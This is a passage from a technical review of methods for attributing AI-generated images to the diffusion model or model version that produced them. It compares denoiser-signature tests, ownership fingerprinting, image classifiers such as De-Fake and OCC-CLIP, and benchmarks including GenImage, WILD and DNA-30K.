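A classifier that looks for the most similar signatures was only 56.1% accurate on the 192 numbers. Individual signatures from the two models evidently overlap, but the models' average signatures differ by a small, consistent shift that a linear classifier can use. In a test with eight models, the linear classifier again reached about 99.9% accuracy, while choosing the model with the nearest average signature reached 78.3%.

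### Which denoiser the signature comes from

These figures are higher than NPC's, but they answer a different question. To identify the source of a picture x from an unknown model M*, Meshram and Chandrasekaran choose the candidate M that minimises

d(Φ(M*, E(x)), Ψ(M)),

where Ψ(M) is the average signature of candidate M and d is a distance. The term Φ(M*, E(x)) is the signature that M*'s own denoiser produces from the picture's latent. To compute it, the investigator must run the unknown source model. Somebody who has only the picture cannot do that, and somebody who can run the model is no longer trying to trace a picture.

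Their robustness tests fit this reading of the formula. They blurred the test pictures so heavily that little fine detail could remain, and the linear classifier still identified the source of 95.6% of pictures from one set of prompts and 99.9% from another. It was less accurate on both sets after cropping or JPEG compression. The blur did shift the signatures, since the accuracy of matching to the nearest average fell to 21.3% on the second set, but the denoisers remained easy to tell apart. Meshram and Chandrasekaran conclude that changes to the pixels cannot erase the fingerprint, "regardless of strength". Taken literally, that would include turning every picture into the same grey square. The square would contain no information about the source, so a test that still succeeded would have to be getting its answer from the denoiser.

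The 98.5% result therefore shows that Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 have measurably different denoisers, but not that anyone can tell which of the two made a given picture. The comparison with pixels and Fourier spectra is also uneven, because those features came from the picture alone, while each signature also came from the model that made the picture.

Finished pictures may still carry evidence of the version, because the classifiers that scored near chance were simple and had only 1,000 pictures. In *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images*, Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan (2026) trained a small neural network on pictures alone. It identified the right generator out of 25 with 98.9% accuracy, and about ten of the 25 share SDXL's autoencoder.

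An investigator could adapt the method by running every candidate on the suspect picture and checking which candidate's signature is closest to its own average. Because the signature mostly describes the denoiser, each candidate's signature would probably be close to its average for any picture, even a photograph. Small deviations might still point to the source, but Meshram and Chandrasekaran report no such test. NPC avoids this problem by running all the candidates on the same picture with the same noise, so the calculation is the same whichever candidate made the picture.

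### Could different models learn the same denoiser?

A more basic problem for every test of this kind is that separately trained models can learn nearly the same function. Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained pairs of denoisers on two non-overlapping sets of face photographs. With up to 100 photographs per set, each network memorised its own. With about 100,000 per set, the two networks learned nearly the same function and generated nearly identical faces from the same starting noise. If two versions of Stable Diffusion converged in this way, their predictions would match, and the error gap that NPC relies on would vanish.

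In the experiment, the denoisers themselves converged, which made the pictures similar. Meshram and Chandrasekaran cite this result as a reason to examine denoisers instead of pictures, but it is at least as much of a problem for their approach as for a classifier of pictures.

The experiment covered a narrow case of training on different data. Both training sets came from one collection of celebrity portraits, and both networks had the same architecture and training procedure, so they were learning the same distribution from different samples. Models in one family often differ in ways that change the distribution itself, such as fine-tuning on pictures of a particular style. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 differ less than that, so the objection applies more strongly to them.

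Pavlova and Wei (2025), in *Diffusion models under low-noise regime*, repeated the experiment and found the same convergence at high noise. They then added much weaker noise to 200 face pictures and measured the cosine similarity between the directions in which the two denoisers would move each picture (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated directions). The similarity was high at a noise strength of 1.0 and fell steadily to 0.55 at 0.001. Over the denoising steps, the two networks' pictures became more similar when denoising started from strong noise and less similar when it started from weak noise.

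The two networks thus produce a similar overall layout of a face but differ in small adjustments, which fits NPC's preference for low to intermediate noise levels. But the figure of 0.55 overstates the usable difference. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise of strength 0.001 changes a pixel by about a quarter of one of an ordinary image file's 256 levels, so rounding alone would hide it. The experiment also used small greyscale pictures and no autoencoder, so the results may not carry over directly to latents.

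Pavlova and Wei present the disagreement as a weakness of diffusion models. At noise levels below about 0.05, denoising even moved the images further from the clean originals. Such errors are useful for identifying the source model if each model makes different ones.

The most direct evidence against the objection is that NPC scored 95.08% on the five versions of Stable Diffusion 1 under identical settings. That test could not have distinguished two models that had converged completely. Yu and colleagues found something similar with GANs, where a different random seed was enough to make two networks' images distinguishable. Convergence still limits NPC, since the closer two backbones come to the same function, the more noise draws it needs to separate them, and no number of draws can separate identical functions.

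### Tests that query a suspect model

Some research on "fingerprinting diffusion models" addresses ownership. A developer suspects that someone else's model is a copy or fine-tuned version of their own and wants evidence. The developer can query the suspect model and does not have to trace an image of unknown origin.

*Fingerprinting Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Teng, Quan and colleagues, 2025) describes one such test, FingerInv. The owner picks a QR code and computes a secret key that makes the owner's model generate it. The key is the starting noise and the noise that the sampler adds at every later step. To make the key specific to one model, the owner adds increasingly strong noise to the QR code and adjusts it so that the denoiser predicts the weak noise well and the strong noise badly. Different models fail in different ways, so the key should not work on another model.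 In tests on four pixel-space models and three latent diffusion models, only matching pairs of key and model produced a scannable code.

Teng and colleagues also tested FingerInv on the near-identical denoisers that Kadkhodaie and colleagues had published, including the pair trained on 100,000 photographs each. Each key reproduced its QR code only on its own network, so even the two denoisers in that pair differ on some inputs. FingerInv uses inputs built to expose the difference, while a method like NPC can use only the difference that appears in generated pictures.

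*Fingerprinting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collapsed Generation* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts for which a model returns almost the same picture whatever the starting noise. This tends to happen with training pictures that the model has memorised. The model's owner collects four such prompts, requests four pictures for each from the suspect model, and measures how similar the pictures are. The owner then uses a statistical test to compare this similarity with that of pictures the owner's model makes from 50 ordinary prompts. If the p-value is below 0.0001, the owner counts the suspect model as a match.

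To test whether collapse is specific to one training run, Huang and colleagues trained four small models with the same design, data and schedule but different random seeds. The inputs chosen for each model produced clearly repetitive pictures only on that model. To make collapse appear sooner, they showed all four models 500 of the training pictures about ten times as often as the rest, which favoured memorisation more than ordinary training would.

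An ownership test should still recognise a model after someone has fine-tuned or compressed it. The FingerInv paper and Huang and colleagues both treat Stable Diffusion 1.5 as a fine-tuned copy of 1.4 that ought to match. The FingerInv key for 1.4 produces a readable code on 1.5. Huang and colleagues' prompts for 1.4 gave p-values of about 9 × 10⁻²¹ on 1.4 itself and 2 × 10⁻²⁰ on 1.5, which is practically the same result. Version attribution, by contrast, has to distinguish the two models, so a good score on an ownership test is no evidence that a method can tell versions apart. An ownership match also does not show that the suspect model made any particular picture.

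Ownership tests also differ in the access they need. FingerInv users have to supply the noise at every step, which both Teng and colleagues and *Lossless Copyright Protection via Intrinsic Model Fingerprinting* (2026) point out is impossible with a commercial service that returns only finished pictures. *DiffIP* (2025) compares the internal features of two models, so it requires the suspect model's weights, and it has to allow for the changes that fine-tuning makes to those features. Collapsing prompts work through an ordinary text box, and Huang and colleagues needed 16 pictures per test.

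## Classifiers trained on example images

Most of the tests described so far require running some part of the model. For a service with private weights, such as DALL-E 3 or Midjourney, an outsider can instead collect images whose source is known, train a classifier to distinguish the sources, and apply it to new images.

A classifier learns its criterion from its training images, whereas AEDR always measures the drop in reconstruction error from one pass to the next. The classifier may rely on fine texture from the decoder, on peaks in the spectrum, or on the colours and compositions that the backbone favours. It may also rely on differences that the source model did not cause. If every image from one source is a PNG and every image from another is a JPEG, traces of JPEG compression are enough to separate them.

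### De-Fake: a picture and its caption

*DE-FAKE* (Sha, Li and colleagues, 2022) identifies an image's source from the image and its prompt. It uses CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained on captioned images. One network turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the other does the same for text, so that an image and a fitting caption get similar embeddings. DE-FAKE joins the two embeddings end to end, and a small neural network scores each source and picks the one with the highest score. If the prompt is unknown, the captioning model BLIP supplies a description.

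De-Fake trained a classifier on 20,000 captioned photographs from MS COCO and 60,000 images that Stable Diffusion, Latent Diffusion and GLIDE generated from the captions. The classifier sorted images into four classes, one for photographs and one for each model. On new images, it chose the right class 93.6% of the time with the original captions and 90.3% with captions generated by BLIP, compared with 25% for random guessing.

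A version that received only the picture reached 86.4%. Sha and colleagues credit the prompt for De-Fake's better result, but some of the gain may come from the difference in networks. De-Fake started from CLIP's pretrained features, while the picture-only version was a ResNet-18 trained from scratch.

A prompt can help a classifier because a photograph contains many details that its caption omits, whereas a text-to-image model has little but the prompt to work from. Across 2,000 captions, CLIP's embeddings of the captions were closer to its embeddings of Stable Diffusion's pictures than to those of the original photographs. This difference mainly helps separate real pictures from generated ones, but it could also separate generators if some follow prompts better than others. For example, GLIDE handles prompts about people badly because its developers removed pictures of people from the training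 data.

De-Fake can also label an image as coming from none of its known sources when its highest score falls below a threshold. Sha and colleagues tried several thresholds on images from an open reimplementation of DALL-E 2, which was not in the training data, and 0.9 worked best. They chose and tested the threshold on images from the same model, so the result may be too favourable.

Later classifiers handle much longer lists of sources. *ForensicJev* (2026) treats attribution as a multiple-choice question with 85 possible sources. The choices in training always include the right answer, so the task is closed-set.

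### OCC-CLIP: learning from fifty pictures

De-Fake needs thousands of pictures from each source, which are expensive to collect from a paid service. Liu, Luo and colleagues designed OCC-CLIP (*Which Model Generated This Image?*, 2024) to check whether a picture came from one particular source, using about 50 example pictures from that source.

OCC-CLIP also uses CLIP, whose usual way to classify a picture is to compare it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog". OCC-CLIP compares it with two phrases, one for pictures from the model under test and one for all others. Most of each phrase consists of 16 adjustable lists of numbers in place of words. Training changes only these lists and leaves CLIP itself fixed, so a few examples can be enough. If s₁ and s₂ are the picture's similarities to the two phrases, the probability that it belongs is

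p = exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂)).

The non-belonging examples are ordinary photographs, which cannot represent every other source. To widen their range, the program slightly changes the pixels of half of them in the direction that increases the classifier's error and trains on the altered versions. In the main test, this raised the average AUROC from 0.926 to 0.955.

The target model in that test was Stable Diffusion, and the other sources were seven older generators. The AUROC ranged from 0.880 against Latent Diffusion to 0.991 against GauGAN. It fell to 0.765 against DeepFloyd, which Liu and colleagues describe as a very similar model with similar training data.

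They also tested a closed model, using 200 pictures they generated with DALL-E 3. The AUROC was 0.975 with 10 example pictures and 0.996 with 50. To choose among several sources, they trained one classifier for each and took the highest score above a threshold. Accuracy fell from 77% with two candidate sources to 67% with six.

OCC-CLIP did much worse in a later test on seven latent diffusion models. In *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution*, Wang and colleagues measured AUROCs between 0.53 for Stable Diffusion 1 and 0.81 for PixArt-XL on unaltered pictures. One likely reason is that OCC-CLIP's training contrasts generated pictures with photographs, which does little to teach the classifier how latent diffusion models differ from one another.

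### Forensic self-descriptions: filters learned from photographs

In *Forensic Self-Descriptions Are All You Need*, Nguyen, Azizpour and Stamm (2025) first train a set of filters, on photographs alone, to predict each pixel from its neighbours. For example, if a row of pixels has the values 20, 33 and 40, a filter that averages the two outer values predicts 30 for the middle pixel and leaves a residual of 3. The residuals contain little of the scene but keep much of the fine texture.

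If training minimized only the total squared residual, all the filters could converge on the same best prediction. The loss therefore adds a penalty that grows as the filters become more alike. Each filter's weights must add up to 1, and the weight on the pixel being predicted must be 0 so that the filter can't copy that pixel.

For each picture, the program then computes the residuals, shrinks them to several sizes, and fits a second set of filters that predict each residual value from the values around it. The weights of these second filters are the picture's self-description. If a decoder leaves a faint correlation between nearby pixels, the weights should reflect it.

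To attribute pictures, the investigator collects examples from each candidate source and models how their self-descriptions vary. The investigator then attributes a new picture to the source whose model fits it best, or to none if even that fit is poor. Nguyen and colleagues report that the method outperformed earlier ones at detecting generated pictures, at open-set attribution and at grouping pictures by source when the sources are unknown. Their tests included pictures from DALL-E 3, Midjourney 6 and Firefly. In the later open-set benchmark from *DNA*, the method attributed 42% of pictures to the right family.

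The first filters come from photographs, so they cannot overfit to particular generators. But the second stage still depends on example images, so differences in how they were resized or saved can affect the result.

### Retrieval from a database of registered pictures

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution as Retrieval*, treat attribution as a search. (Hongsong Wang led this work, and Chao Wang led AEDR and *DNA*.) Their method, LIDA, keeps a database with a few registered pictures from each generator and looks for the closest match:

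1. For each colour value from 0 to 255, keep only the last three binary digits. If all three are 0, write 0, and otherwise write 255. A value of 200 becomes 0 because it is a multiple of 8, and 203 becomes 255.
2. Pass the resulting picture, which has lost most of its visible content, through a neural network to get a list of features.
3. Decide from the features whether the picture is real or generated.
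4. If it is generated, find the registered picture with the most similar features and return its source.

The network first learns to classify ImageNet photographs from these reduced pictures. A short second round of training then adapts it to the database, using the registered pictures and an equal number of photographs. One part of the loss pulls the features of each generator's pictures towards a common centre, and the other separates generated pictures from real ones.

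With ten registered pictures per generator, LIDA identified the correct source for 54.0% of pictures from GenImage, a collection with eight generators and real photographs, where guessing would give 11%. On WildFake, which has ten groups of generators plus photographs, it was correct for 62.3%, compared with 9% for guessing. Networks that used ordinary colour pictures reached 17% to 22% on GenImage and 28% to 32% on WildFake.

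These averages combine very different accuracies for different sources. On GenImage, LIDA was right for 98.5% of BigGAN's pictures but only 23.6% of Stable Diffusion 1.4's, 50.3% of Stable Diffusion 1.5's and 13.1% of those from Wukong, a similar diffusion model. The average for these three diffusion models is 29%, below the 33% expected from guessing at random among them.

OmniDFA, from *Few-Shot Synthetic Image Attribution* (2025), can identify a new generator from a few example images. It is first trained on images from 45 generators to compare image sources in general. It then averages the features of the new generator's examples and compares other images with that average.

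The subject of the registered pictures affects this kind of matching. For *Representation and Reference Selection in Training-Free Synthetic Image Attribution*, Li, Bongini and colleagues (2026) generated 12,000 pictures with ten models, using the same prompts for every model and six kinds of subject, from faces to satellite views. They matched 1,200 of the pictures to ten references per model, using features from different layers of CLIP's image network.

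| Layer of CLIP | References on any subject | References on the same kind of subject |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 38% | 57% |
| 12 | 67% | 85% |
| 24 (final) | 21% | 29% |

CLIP's final layer mainly describes what a picture shows, so a picture of a dog tends to match pictures of other animals, whatever their source. The middle layers keep more evidence of the generator, and using reference images of the same kind of subject removes much of the remaining interference from content. With 100 such references per model, accuracy at layer 12 reached 95.7%, compared with 10% for guessing. De-Fake and OCC-CLIP both use CLIP's final output, which may have limited their accuracy.

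Li and colleagues also applied LIDA's network to these pictures. It correctly identified the source model for 18% of them with references on any subject and 22% with matched subjects. They seem not to have adapted the network to the ten models, which could explain part of the drop from 54%.

### Developers' classifiers for their own pictures

A developer can generate as many training pictures as it wants from its own model, even if the model is closed to everyone else. In May 2024, OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* announced a classifier for pictures from DALL-E 3. According to The Decoder, OpenAI gave selected research institutions access to it. In internal tests, the classifier recognised 98% of DALL-E 3's pictures and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5% of pictures not made by AI and 5% to 10% of pictures from other companies' models.

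The tool flags 5% to 10% of pictures from other generators, which would be a poor result for a general AI detector, but in verifying DALL-E 3 images all of those matches are false. Suppose a collection holds 1,000 pictures from DALL-E 3 and 10,000 from other generators. The tool would flag 980 of the DALL-E 3 pictures and between 500 and 1,000 of the others, so only a half to two-thirds of its matches would be correct. Adding 10,000 photographs would produce fewer than 50 more false matches.

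Quartz reported OpenAI's statement that compression, cropping and changes in saturation had little effect on its image classifier. ZDNET's *OpenAI's new tool can detect its own DALL-E 3 AI images* repeated an OpenAI researcher's remark that changing a picture's hue made the tool less effective. OpenAI had earlier withdrawn a classifier for AI-written text because it was not accurate enough. In a case study for the Partnership on AI, *How OpenAI is building disclosure into every DALL-E image*, the company cites that experience as a reason for releasing the image classifier slowly.

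OpenAI's later public account of its work, *Advancing content provenance*, emphasizes Content Credentials, signed metadata that states where a file came from. OpenAI began adding them to DALL-E 3 images in 2024 and later added them to the output of its newer image and video generators, ImageGen and Sora. The company has also obtained conformance status under C2PA, the technical standard behind the credentials. Checking the credentials doesn't require inferring the source from the pixels, but it works only while the metadata stays with the file.

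The California AI Transparency Act may keep developers' detection tools in use. It requires the providers it covers to make such tools publicly accessible, as Wang and colleagues note in *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution*.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a difference between the training images from each source that lets a classifier tell the sources apart but does not come from the models themselves. A classifier that relies on a shortcut can score well on test images that share the difference and then fail on images from elsewhere.

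Image size is a common cause of differences between the inputs a classifier receives from different models. In the De-Fake experiments, Stable Diffusion's images were 512 pixels wide, while those from Latent Diffusion and GLIDE were 256. Networks like CLIP's need inputs of a fixed size, often 224 pixels. Shrinking a 512-pixel image to that size packs more detail into each pixel than shrinking a 256-pixel image, so the original size affects how sharp the result is.

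The OCC-CLIP results would fit such a shortcut. Liu and colleagues generated pictures from COCO captions with Stable Diffusion, Latent Diffusion, VQ-Diffusion, GLIDE and GALIP. When any of the last four was the model under test, the AUROC for separating its pictures from Stable Diffusion's was above 0.99. For separating them from those of the other three, it ranged from 0.65 to 0.93. Subject matter is unlikely to explain the gap, because the captions came from the same source. Image size could explain it if Stable Diffusion's pictures were again the only large ones, but Stable Diffusion may also have a more distinctive style. Liu and colleagues did not test either explanation.

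Compression can be a similar shortcut, because photographs from the web are usually JPEG files, while researchers often save generated pictures as PNG. This difference especially affects the last three binary digits, which LIDA uses, because JPEG compression changes many of them. Subject matter also becomes a shortcut when one source supplies portraits and another landscapes.

An experimenter can remove many shortcuts by generating every source's images from the same prompts, at the same size, and saving them in the same way. Resizing the images afterwards works less well, because images of different original sizes have to be shrunk by different amounts. Cropping patches of equal size avoids resizing, but a patch from a larger image still shows less of the scene.

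Another way to check for a shortcut is to change the suspected cue between training and testing. Sha and colleagues trained De-Fake on COCO captions and tested it on captions from Flickr30k, a different collection of photographs. The version that used only the image scored 86.3%, almost the same as on COCO, so it had not merely learned COCO's subjects. Image size differed between the sources in both collections, so this test could not show whether the classifier relied on size.

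A third check is to train a classifier on the suspected cue alone, such as file size or picture width. If it does nearly as well as the main classifier, the main classifier's accuracy is not evidence that it uses anything else. An experimenter can also split one model's pictures into two groups, process each group the way a different source's pictures were processed, and train a classifier to separate them. Any accuracy above chance must come from the processing. Yu and colleagues' comparison of two GANs with the same seed and data served a similar purpose.

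Some cues, such as a model's preference for certain colours, are harder to classify. This preference comes from the model's backbone and can help identify the model, but a user of another model can imitate the style.

### Variants that share a decoder

The closed-set test in *DNA* controls for several of these cues. Wang and colleagues used the same captions for all models, and different captions for calibration and testing. Pictures from models in the same family were also the same size. De-Fake identified the right variant for 59.89% of pictures on average, compared with 20% to 33% for guessing, depending on the family.

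The results by family come from a second experiment, in which AEDR first chose the family and each method then chose the variant. The table gives accuracy among the pictures whose family AEDR identified correctly, which is the combined accuracy divided by AEDR's. De-Fake's average is 60.4%, close to the direct measurement.

| Family | Same generation settings | Guessing | De-Fake | OCC-CLIP | Self-descriptions | OmniDFA |
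|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | yes | 20% | 30% | 23% | 20% | 20% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | yes | 25% | 62% | 49% | 33% | 36% |
| FLUX.2 | yes | 33% | 69% | 47% | 45% | 56% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | no | 25% | 67% | 33% | 57% | 52% |
| SDXL | no | 25% | 68% | 43% | 42% | 47% |
| FLUX.1 | no | 25% | 66% | 45% | 63% | 57% |

The first row is consistent with the near-chance results that Meshram and Chandrasekaran got from pixel values and Fourier spectra on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5. With the same decoder and settings, the five versions produce nearly the same texture. Self-descriptions, which record only texture, did no better than guessing. De-Fake's 30% suggests that style and content add a little information.

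In other families, the models differ more visibly. Two of the four Stable Diffusion 2 variants are fine-tuned and have names that refer to typography and cartoons. A classifier that recognised these two by style and guessed between the other two would be right for 75% of pictures. De-Fake could therefore reach its 62% accuracy without detecting any subtle trace of the backbone.

Differences in generation settings probably helped too. Self-descriptions were at most 12 percentage points better than guessing in the three families with matched settings, but 17 to 38 points better in the others. The number of denoising steps may affect fine texture, and a classifier that learned that texture would fail when a user chose a different number of steps.

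De-Fake might have done better with more data. It was trained on 500 pictures per variant in this test, compared with 20,000 per source in the original study. When Sha and colleagues cut their training set from a total of 80,000 pictures to 5,000, accuracy fell from 94.6% to 73.6%. More training data, a better network and more distinctive models could each explain why the picture-only network of Livne and colleagues did so much better than De-Fake.

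## Testing a detector across model versions

A detector's score can partly reflect the generation settings of its test pictures, as it probably did for self-descriptions. A detector also can't be tuned on a model that does not exist yet, so a high score on last year's models is weak evidence that it will work on pictures from this year's.

### What a sound test needs

A test of how a detector copes with new versions should meet five conditions:

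- Some of the test pictures come from model versions that nobody used to tune the detector.
- Every model receives the same prompts and, where possible, the same sampler, number of steps, guidance and picture size.
- The test includes photographs, because a detector's error rate on other generators' pictures can differ widely from its error rate on photographs.
- The test includes generators that are not on the candidate list, because only they can show whether the detector answers "none of these" when it should.
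- The experimenter fixes every threshold before scoring the test pictures.

Choosing a detector's threshold from the test scores can make it look much better than it is. In *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution*, Wang and colleagues measured a true positive rate of 94.6% for AEDR when they chose thresholds this way, letting 1% of pictures that didn't come from the model pass. When they instead set one threshold per model on separate pictures, 100 from each source, and kept it for all the tests, AEDR's true positive rate on unaltered pictures fell to 75.4%, while its false positive rate was still about 1%.

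Some of that fall instead occurred because the separate pictures included compressed and edited copies, so a single threshold had to suit both these and the unaltered pictures. But the same procedure lowered the true positive rate of the strongest version of SpCon, the group's later method, only from 99.9% to 99.8%. That version also learns from example pictures of the competing sources.

*AI-GenBench* (2025) offers a way to meet the first condition. It trains a detector on generators from one period, tests it on generators from the next, then updates it and repeats. The benchmark covers 36 generators but tests only whether an image is real or generated. An attribution test could use the same design, except that the right answer for images from a new model would be "none of these" until somebody adds that model to the list.

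### GenImage and WILD

*GenImage* (2023) introduced one of the largest collections of generated pictures. According to Wang and colleagues in *Attribution as Retrieval*, it contains 1,350,000 generated pictures and 1,331,167 photographs from ImageNet. *Fake or JPEG?* (2024), a study of biases in such collections, describes the usual procedure, which is to train a detector on one generator's pictures and a similar number of photographs, then test it on pictures from the other generators.

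This procedure measures how well real-or-generated detection carries over to other models, and some train-test pairs make even that easy. GenImage's eight generators include Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, which share a decoder, so a detector trained on one and tested on the other has already been trained on images from the same decoder. GenImage has no flow-matching models and sets no generators aside as unknown.

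Bongini, Mandelli and colleagues (2025) collected the images in *WILD* specifically for attribution. They gave ten generators, six of them commercial services, the same 1,000 prompts for head-and-shoulders portraits. They also included 1,000 portraits from each of ten other generators, to be used only as unknown sources. *WILD* has no photographs, so researchers cannot use it to test whether a detector would attribute a real portrait to one of the first ten generators.

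XceptionNet, an image classifier that scored small patches of each picture, correctly identified which of the ten known generators made each unaltered test picture. SDXL Turbo made pictures of 512 by 512 pixels while the others made them at 1024 by 1024, but that difference could have helped identify only SDXL Turbo.

Unknown generators were harder to handle. Bongini and colleagues set a threshold at which the classifier would reject 5% of a validation set from the known generators, then applied it to the test pictures. XceptionNet identified nearly all the known pictures correctly, but it attributed 30% of the unknown ones to one of the ten listed generators. Its scores separated known from unknown pictures well, but the threshold was too loose. One chosen afterwards from the test scores could have accepted 96% of the known pictures and only 5% of the unknown ones.

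Even 30% may be optimistic. The unknown generators did not use the same prompts as the known ones, and three of them are versions of the GAN StyleGAN. A classifier may have rejected some of their images because of how the portraits looked, which would not help it reject images from a new model by a familiar company.

### DNA-30K

In *DNA*, Wang and colleagues built a collection called DNA-30K because earlier ones contained few variants of the same family and few flow-matching models. It has 1,000 pictures from each of 30 sources:

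- 24 models from six families, which the detector has to identify
- three generators outside those families: PixArt-XL, Qwen-Image and Kandinsky 3
- three sets of photographs, from MS COCO, ImageNet and LAION

Each source's 1,000 pictures are split in half, with 500 for calibration or training and 500 for the final test. All the generators used the same human-written COCO captions, but the two halves have different captions, so a method cannot score better by memorizing prompts.

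The table shows the generation settings. Where a cell has one number, all the variants in the family used it.

| Family | Variants | Picture width and height | Steps | Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.5 | 512 | 50 | 7.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 2-base, 2.1-base, typography, cartoon | 512 | 50 | 7.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 3-medium, 3.5-medium, 3.5-large, 3.5-large-turbo | 1024 | 28, 40, 28, 4 | 7.0, 4.5, 3.5, 0 |
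| SDXL | base-0.9, base-1.0, SSD-1B, Segmind-Vega | 1024 | 40, 40, 30, 25 | 7.5, 7.5, 7.5, 9.0 |
| FLUX.1 | dev, Krea-dev, lite-8B, Chroma1-HD | 1024 | 50, 28, 28, 40 | 3.5, 3.5, 3.5, 3.0 |
| FLUX.2 | dev, klein-base-4B, klein-base-9B | 1024 | 50 | 4.0 |

Models in the Stable Diffusion 1, Stable Diffusion 2 and FLUX.2 families used matched settings, including the sampler. In the other three families, each model used its recommended settings. Recommended settings are closer to how people use the models, but they give a detector extra clues to the variant.

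One of the unknown generators, PixArt-XL, is a fair challenge because its autoencoder appears to be a fine-tuned copy of Stable Diffusion 1's. A test for the Stable Diffusion 1 family could easily accept PixArt-XL's images.

Picture size also makes the challenge easier. All three unknown generators made pictures of 1024 by 1024 pixels, and none of the photographs is more than 640 pixels wide. The tests for Stable Diffusion 1 and 2 therefore included no unknown generator that makes pictures at those models' size, and the tests for the four newer families included no large photographs. A high-resolution photograph could be harder to reject than these, because large pictures tend to be easier to reproduce.

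| | GenImage | WILD | DNA-30K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generators to identify | 8 | 10 | 24, in six families |
| Pictures per generator | about 169,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Subjects | ImageNet categories | portraits | COCO captions |
| Photographs | 1,331,167 | none | 3,000 |
| Unknown generators | none | 10 | 3 |

### Requiring exactly one family to match

DNA's joint rule assigns an image to a family only if exactly one of the six AEDR tests accepts it, and otherwise labels it "unknown". Wang and colleagues do not break ties by taking the lowest score, because each family's scores follow their own distribution, so a score that is typical for one family may be unusual for another.

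The table compares accuracy in separate yes-or-no tests with accuracy under the joint rule. The joint figures give the share of each family's pictures that were assigned to the right family. In the last column, a picture counts as correct only if DNA also identified the exact variant.

| Family | LatentTracer, yes or no | LatentTracer, joint | DNA, yes or no | DNA, joint | DNA, family and variant |
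|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | 97.58% | 8.68% | 98.79% | 98.76% | 93.92% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 98.09% | 1.80% | 99.04% | 97.75% | 96.40% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 67.59% | 40.25% | 96.20% | 89.85% | 86.30% |
| SDXL | 55.30% | 38.05% | 99.15% | 89.20% | 87.05% |
| FLUX.1 | 67.79% | 22.65% | 94.37% | 89.15% | 88.60% |
| FLUX.2 | 73.32% | 31.67% | 98.98% | 88.80% | 82.40% |
| Average | 76.61% | 23.85% | 97.76% | 92.25% | 89.11% |

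LatentTracer's test for Stable Diffusion 1 was right 97.58% of the time, but the joint rule correctly identified only 8.68% of that family's pictures because the tests for the newer families also accepted them. In the earlier AEDR experiments, Wang and colleagues found that LatentTracer's test for FLUX.1 accepted 407 of 500 pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5, and its test for Stable Diffusion 3.5 accepted 459. Such an error lowers only the score of the family whose test made it when the tests are yes-or-no, but under the joint rule it also lowers the score of the picture's true family.

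DNA lost much less accuracy, but the same mechanism is visible. The test for SDXL was 99.15% accurate, yet a tenth of SDXL's images were still not correctly attributed. Identifying the variant as well lowered accuracy by another three percentage points on average. NPC, which compares the backbones' predictions, identified the variants.

The best complete rival was OmniDFA, which learns a new generator from a few example images and identified both family and variant for 26.45% of images. Self-descriptions reached 17.23%, LatentTracer 6.93%, De-Fake 6.77% and OCC-CLIP 2.81%. Random guessing among the 24 models would give about 4%. The rivals could have done better had they been built for this rule. Using OmniDFA to choose the family and then NPC to choose the variant raised accuracy to 55.96%.

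DNA rejected 93.70% of the pictures from the six unknown sources, and the best competing method, OCC-CLIP, rejected 88.30%. A detector that labeled every picture "unknown" would score 100% on this measure. OCC-CLIP also failed to identify the right family for about 95% of the pictures from known models.

With 500 test pictures from each unknown source, 93.70% means that DNA wrongly assigned 189 of 3,000 pictures to a model family. Wang and colleagues report only this combined figure. If all 189 came from the three generators and none from the photographs, the error rate for unknown generators would be 12.6%, so the result for a new model could be noticeably worse than the average.

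### Other samplers and smaller calibration sets

Users choose their own generation settings, so Wang and colleagues repeated the DNA test on two families with different sampling settings. For SDXL, they tried four alternatives, with 25 to 50 steps. Accuracy in identifying both family and variant ranged from 84.25% to 87.90%, compared with 87.05% at the default settings. For FLUX.1, they kept the usual sampler but changed how it spaces the noise levels. Accuracy ranged from 87.45% to 91.30%, compared with 88.60% at the default.

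These runs also help show whether NPC relied on differences in settings to tell apart the variants in the unmatched families. Each alternative used the same number of steps and the same guidance value for every variant in a family. NPC still chose the right variant for 94.55% to 96.75% of SDXL's pictures and at least 98.40% of FLUX.1's, compared with 97.00% and 99.30% at the default settings, so differences in these settings can explain little of its accuracy on those two families. Stable Diffusion 3, where one variant used 4 steps and no guidance, had no such check. None of the runs used fewer than 25 steps or a much higher or lower guidance value.

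With 40 calibration pictures per family and per variant instead of the usual 100, average accuracy for family and variant fell only from 89.11% to 87.62%. It was 80.37% with ten pictures and 83.25% with five. Five pictures cannot be better than ten, so with so few, the choice of pictures evidently matters as much as their number.

SDXL was less stable than the averages suggest. Its accuracy dropped from 87.05% to 77.00% when the calibration set shrank from 100 pictures to 80, and it did not recover at smaller sizes. This is probably because so few pictures determine the threshold. AEDR sets the threshold so that about 3% of a model family's own pictures fail, which leaves only about three of 100 calibration pictures beyond it. Removing one or two of them can move the threshold considerably.

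### A new model with its own autoencoder

A new release affects a detector differently depending on which parts of the model are new and whether its developer publishes them. Some releases, such as FLUX.2, have their own autoencoder. Until an investigator adds the new family to the detector, it should label that family's images "unknown". DNA's 93.70% is the best available estimate of how often it will do so.

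If the developer publishes the autoencoder, an investigator can add the model family quickly by generating about 100 images, running AEDR on them and setting a threshold. The existing thresholds do not change.

Each added family still makes the joint rule harder to satisfy, because one more test could wrongly accept a picture. Wang and colleagues measured this by trying every combination of the six families. For FLUX.2 pictures, average accuracy under the joint rule fell from 98.47% with FLUX.2 alone to 95.76% with one other family, 91.74% with three others and 88.80% with all five others. For Stable Diffusion 1, it fell only from 99.16% to 98.76%.

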